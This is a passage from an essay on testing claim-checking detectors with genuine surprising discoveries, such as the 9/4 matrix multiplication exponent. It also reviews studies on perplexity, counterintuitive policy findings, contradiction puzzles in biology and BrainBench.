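2. Ask the detector's model the question without evidence, and keep the item only if the model gives the old answer.
3. Collect the evidence that convinced specialists, and write a shorter version if it is very long.
4. Add an unsurprising result from the same field and period, with its evidence.
5. Add a surprising claim that turned out to be wrong, with the argument its authors gave.

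The unsurprising result is the control, like the original biography in the injected test. The failed claim is a type of statement that injected sets lack, a surprising one that somebody took seriously although the evidence for it was bad.

Findings made after the end of a model's training can supply test cases, but most don't contradict anything the model believes. A new measurement about which the model has no belief belongs with the fictional entities. Results that specialists describe as unexpected are better candidates. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) described an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, that many physicists had expected not to occur. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit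 apart, a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

Medical reversals are cases where a better study shows that an accepted treatment doesn't work or does harm. Older changes of medical opinion are of little use for testing detectors on current models. For example, *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) mentions the discovery that a bacterium plays a role in stomach ulcers, which first met with scepticism. Any current model has learned about the bacterium, so the discovery no longer conflicts with its prior. A tester needs either reversals that came after the model's training or an older model trained before the reversal.

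Counterintuitive policy results have the same problem. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, collected 40 such findings from economics and social science, along with more intuitive ones. One of the counterintuitive findings is that parents picked up their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced fines. All the studies date from 1990 to 2020 and are prominent enough to appear in most training data. Some models still get the answers wrong, so the tester has to measure each model's prior instead of assuming that it matches human intuition.

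A tester could also train an older model on the genuine papers. This would have the side effects of SDF, but it would at least teach the model something true.

### A worked case: the matrix multiplication exponent

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a good candidate because the old expectation is well documented. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen tried in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, and instead found a way to do it with seven. Mathematicians then lowered the exponent over five decades from about 2.81 to about 2.371, and the goal in the 2021 article is 2. The exponent can't go below 2 because the product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries.

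OpenAI's October 2026 proof that the exponent is at most 9/4 continued the trend towards 2, but its 24 November proof that the exponent is also at least 9/4 ended that trend. The two results can be compared because they concern the same quantity and came from the same company within eight weeks. If a detector passes the upper bound with its proof but flags the lower bound with its proof, a likely reason is that the lower bound is surprising.

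The pair isn't perfectly matched, because outside researchers have checked the upper bound much more thoroughly than the lower bound. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) re-proves the upper bound for every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. It also lists seven other papers that simplify or extend the original proof. The paper is dated 9 November and still gives 2 as the lower bound.

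Their argument is short enough to show a detector in outline. It compares multiplying matrices with multiplying polynomials. Let P(a, b) measure how much matrix multiplication one can get out of multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients. Doğan and colleagues prove that P has these properties:

- Swapping *a* and *b* changes nothing, and P(1, b) = b.
- Each further increase in *b* adds no more to P than the increase before it.
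- P(a, 4a − 1) is at least three times P(a, a).

Going from *b* = *a* to *b* = 4*a* − 1 takes about 3*a* steps and adds at least 2P(a, a), so the average step adds at least about 2P/(3a). The earliest steps add the most, so they add at least this much. Lengthening both polynomials by one coefficient therefore adds about 4P/(3a) or more, which makes P(a, a) grow at least as fast as a^(4/3). The cost of multiplying polynomials sets a limit on the other side. With ω as the matrix exponent:

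a^(4/3) ≤ P(a, a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

For very large *a*, this is possible only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4. Doğan and colleagues use the same principle in a simpler calculation, which gives ω ≤ 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.3211. That already beats the earlier record.

A tester can turn this outline into a passage with bad evidence by changing one number. If P(a, a) grew as fast as a^(3/2), the same comparison would give 3/2 ≤ 3/ω, and the exponent would be 2, the value most experts expected. A detector that passes this corrupted proof but flags the sound proof of 9/4 is responding to the conclusion instead of the argument.

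*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) also supports the upper bound, giving an explicit recursive algorithm whose exponent can be made as close to 9/4 as one likes. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that no combination of its ingredients can produce a better upper bound. This result is a useful test because a detector should not accept the limit of one method as evidence that every method has reached its limit.

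The lower bound needs a different kind of argument, which Kasanmascheff outlines in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The proof starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring items to find repeats. If the exponent were below 9/4, one could use fast matrix multiplication to compress many such networks into one. Repeating the compression would make the network smaller than the minimum size the paper derives for this task, which is a contradiction.

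The paper also gives an explicit minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, rounded up, for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, not counting additions. For 4-by-4 matrices this is only 12, far below the 48 multiplications of the best method for complex numbers that Kasanmascheff mentions. The new minimum exceeds n² only when *n* is greater than 16, so a lack of evidence from small matrices is not a valid reason for a detector to reject the claim.

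The preprint runs to 111 pages, according to Xataka, so the tester should prepare the evidence in several forms: the bare claim, a one-page outline, the full proof, and a statement of which parts the proof checker Lean has accepted. Comparing the detector's scores across these forms would show whether it responds to the argument or to the assurance that a computer has checked it. A detector can reasonably rely on the computer check, but the tester would then learn little about how it would treat a discovery in medicine, where no such check exists.

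Reports differ on what the Lean proof covers. On 25 November, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reported that the proof left out circuits that use division. Kasanmascheff reports that it covers the exponent even with division, but not the explicit minimum for every size. A tester should take the label from the formal statement and write the claim to match it.

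The right verdict also depends on which evidence the detector has. Kasanmascheff describes a September preprint in which the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims an exponent of 2, which OpenAI's theorem rules out. This gives the tester a claim that fits the old expectation and is false:

| Evidence shown | "At most 9/4" | "Exactly 9/4" | "Exactly 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound proof only | Supported | Not settled | Not settled |
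| Proofs of both bounds | Supported | Supported | Contradicted |
| Zhi-Wei Sun's preprint | Supported | Contradicted | Asserted, but false |

A detector that passes "exactly 2" is correct if it checks only whether the preprint supports the claim, but it has missed an error if it checks whether the claim is true. The most informative test compares the detector's score for "exactly 2" when given the preprint with its score for "exactly 9/4" when given OpenAI's proofs. If it rates "exactly 2" as better supported, it probably favours the familiar answer.

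The source could also affect the verdict. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* reports that OpenAI calls its collection "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers". This label may make a detector more likely to flag the claim for a reason unrelated to the number, so the tester should show the evidence with and without the label.

The exponent of 2.25 and the existence of a proof could each be surprising. Kasanmascheff reports that Scott Aaronson, who studies computational complexity, was most surprised that anyone could prove an exponent above 2 at all. A detector might likewise rate the exponent as plausible but the existence of a proof as implausible. Testing the two claims separately would show which one it flags. There seem to be no published results for any detector on this case.

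### What real surprises show so far

The largest body of evidence concerns perplexity. Zhang and Evans computed the perplexity of more than 2 million paper abstracts under five open models, using papers that came out after each model's training data ended. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than others, as did papers that a panel of 11 scientists called surprising. Unusual wording explains little of this difference. When Zhang and Evans replaced words with synonyms, the perplexity of an abstract settled within half a standard deviation of its original value.

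This supports the prediction that a detector would flag discoveries too often if it relied on perplexity measured without the evidence. It doesn't show how often, because the breakthrough comparison involves only a few dozen papers and Zhang and Evans set no threshold for flagging. It also doesn't show what happens when the model reads the evidence before the claim. An abstract contains much more than its main finding, so its perplexity doesn't measure only how surprising that finding is.

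Papers with the highest perplexity were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Among 8,005 conference papers, average review scores rose with perplexity, but the correlation was as low as 0.03 for some models. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated.

The five models ranked the papers almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.93. If that holds for newer models, a tester can't remove the bias by averaging perplexity over several of them, because they would all assign high perplexity to the same papers.

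Results on policy findings were more mixed. Four models answered the 40 cases with five different prompts, ten times each. In 26 of the cases, the models had to say whether a policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. They were right 69% of the time on the counterintuitive findings and 68.2% on the obvious ones, so they were not generally less accurate on surprising findings. But GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counterintuitive answers right, while GPT-4.1 got only 43.2%.

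The difference appeared when the models reasoned step by step, which raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious findings but by only 13.8 on the counterintuitive ones. Yanjie He suggests that the reasoning starts from the same intuition that caused the error. Similarly, the GPT-4o judge that Lee and colleagues tested sometimes used its reasoning to overrule the reference, but He's models were given no evidence in the prompt.

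In the same study, taking a majority vote over the ten repetitions raised accuracy on the counterintuitive findings only from 69% to 71.9%. The models mostly repeated the same wrong answers, so semantic entropy would probably miss many of these errors. Accuracy on these findings was 70% for a plain question but fell to 41.6% when the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. This matters for detectors that use a search tool, because a real discovery often contradicts a genuine consensus, and the search will find that consensus.

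The evidence from biology comes from *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026). In its puzzles, 12 laboratories had repeated some of each other's experiments, but some laboratories' records had every increase and decrease reversed. The model had to work out which records were reversed. In each puzzle, one solution satisfied 23 of 24 constraints and another satisfied 22. In one version of the reports, the solution that satisfied 22 fitted expected biology better. In another version, Zeevi and colleagues reversed both reports of selected experiments, which removed this advantage without changing the constraints.

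| Version of the puzzle | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 96% | 90% |
| Reports, biology favours the other solution | 27% | 65% |
| Reports, biology favours neither | 79% | 77% |

The table shows how often each model found the solution with 23 constraints, over 48 puzzles. Claude chose the other solution 71% of the time when biology favoured it. The change for GPT-5.6 Sol was not statistically significant. Claude's low score rose when the prompt asked it to look for a formal structure, and it found the best-supported solution in 44% of the puzzles. Adding a sentence saying that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised this to 92%.

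Claude's choice may not have been an ordinary mistake. The two solutions differed by a single constraint, and the expected one agreed with the known direction of effects in 15 to 21 more reports. A biologist might well have preferred it too, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints is always more scientific. GPT-5.6 Sol also helped write the experiments and suggested what counted as the expected direction. The study shows that a strong current model's expectations can determine how it interprets a body of evidence, but not that the model would reject a real discovery backed by clear evidence.

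BrainBench tests how well models predict neuroscience results. For this test, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from recent journal articles and changed the results in each one while keeping the text coherent. For each of fifteen models, the version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice of the real abstract. The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists.

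The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the results, so they were using the background and methods as well. They were more often right when they were more confident, as measured by the difference in perplexity between the two versions. For these findings, a detector that flagged whichever version had the higher perplexity would have been right about four times in five. That figure applies to pairs with one real and one altered abstract, so the reliability of a flag in practice would depend on how common false claims are.

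BrainBench's results are consistent with the results on breakthrough papers. BrainBench compares two versions of the same paper, and most published results are fairly predictable from their methods. Zhang and Evans compare different papers and find that the celebrated ones are less predictable, so a prior that is right about most findings can still be wrong about the few that matter most.

The BrainBench abstracts that models got wrong would make a useful companion set. On average, a model preferred the false version of about 37 of the 200 abstracts. The tester could keep those where the preference was strong, show a detector the methods and data from the paper, and see whether it accepts the real result. The models tended to find the same items difficult, with an average correlation of 0.75, so one set could serve several detectors. Newer models may have learned these papers, so the tester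 would have to repeat the selection with recent articles.

### Problems with real findings

A companion set will usually be too small to measure the conflict penalty precisely. Even He's collection has only eight counterintuitive findings that require a direction as the answer. If a detector flags 9 of 30 real discoveries, the 95% confidence interval for its flag rate runs from about 17% to 48%. A set of that size can still expose a serious mismatch. If the detector had flagged only 2% of faithful answers in the injected test, it would be almost impossible for the same rate to produce 9 flags out of 30 by chance, and the tester would know that the injected result doesn't carry over to real discoveries.

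The items may also not be independent, because several of the best candidates from 2026 are results in mathematics or theoretical computer science from OpenAI's models. A detector biased against AI-written proofs could flag all of them for the same reason. Results from other laboratories and fields would help more than another theorem from the same collection.

A companion set becomes less useful as its answers leak. Within days of the November paper, news sites in several languages had reported that the exponent is 9/4, and models trained on these pages will no longer have 2 as their prior. A detector with web search can already find the answer. The tester should repeat the closed-book question for every new model and keep a copy of the evidence as it stood on a fixed date. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues checked for leakage by looking for abstracts that were hard to compress but easy for the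 model to predict, which suggests memorisation. They also confirmed that the models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. These checks found no sign of leakage, but they can't rule out that a model was trained on a related conference talk or preprint.

Hindsight affects which findings the tester chooses. People tend to remember a discovery as more shocking than it was and to forget surprising claims that failed. They also disagree about what is counterintuitive. When three people classified the policy findings, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It helps to have a dated record of what people expected beforehand and to include claims that failed. The papers that OpenAI withdrew in October are candidates if their claims were surprising, and the heavily discounted papers with high perplexity that Zhang and Evans identified could supply more.

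Labels can also change. Researchers still dispute the finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime, which was the hardest in He's collection, with 38% accuracy. Some of the models' errors on it may be reasonable doubts. The tester should date every label, report results separately for findings with a formal proof or several replications, and recalculate the scores if a paper is withdrawn.

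Recording a detector's verdict before anyone knows the answer avoids hindsight. The circuit bound in OpenAI's November paper is suitable for this. Fakti.bg reports that it puts the minimum for a list of n items at n(log n)^a gates, where a is some positive constant. All earlier known bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University thinks the bound may matter more than the matrix result. A separate preprint with a bound of this kind appeared on 4 December. A tester could give a detector both texts now, store its scores, and grade them once specialists have checked the proofs. One verdict proves very little, but a few dozen, collected over a year or two, would form a companion set that nobody had chosen for its answers.
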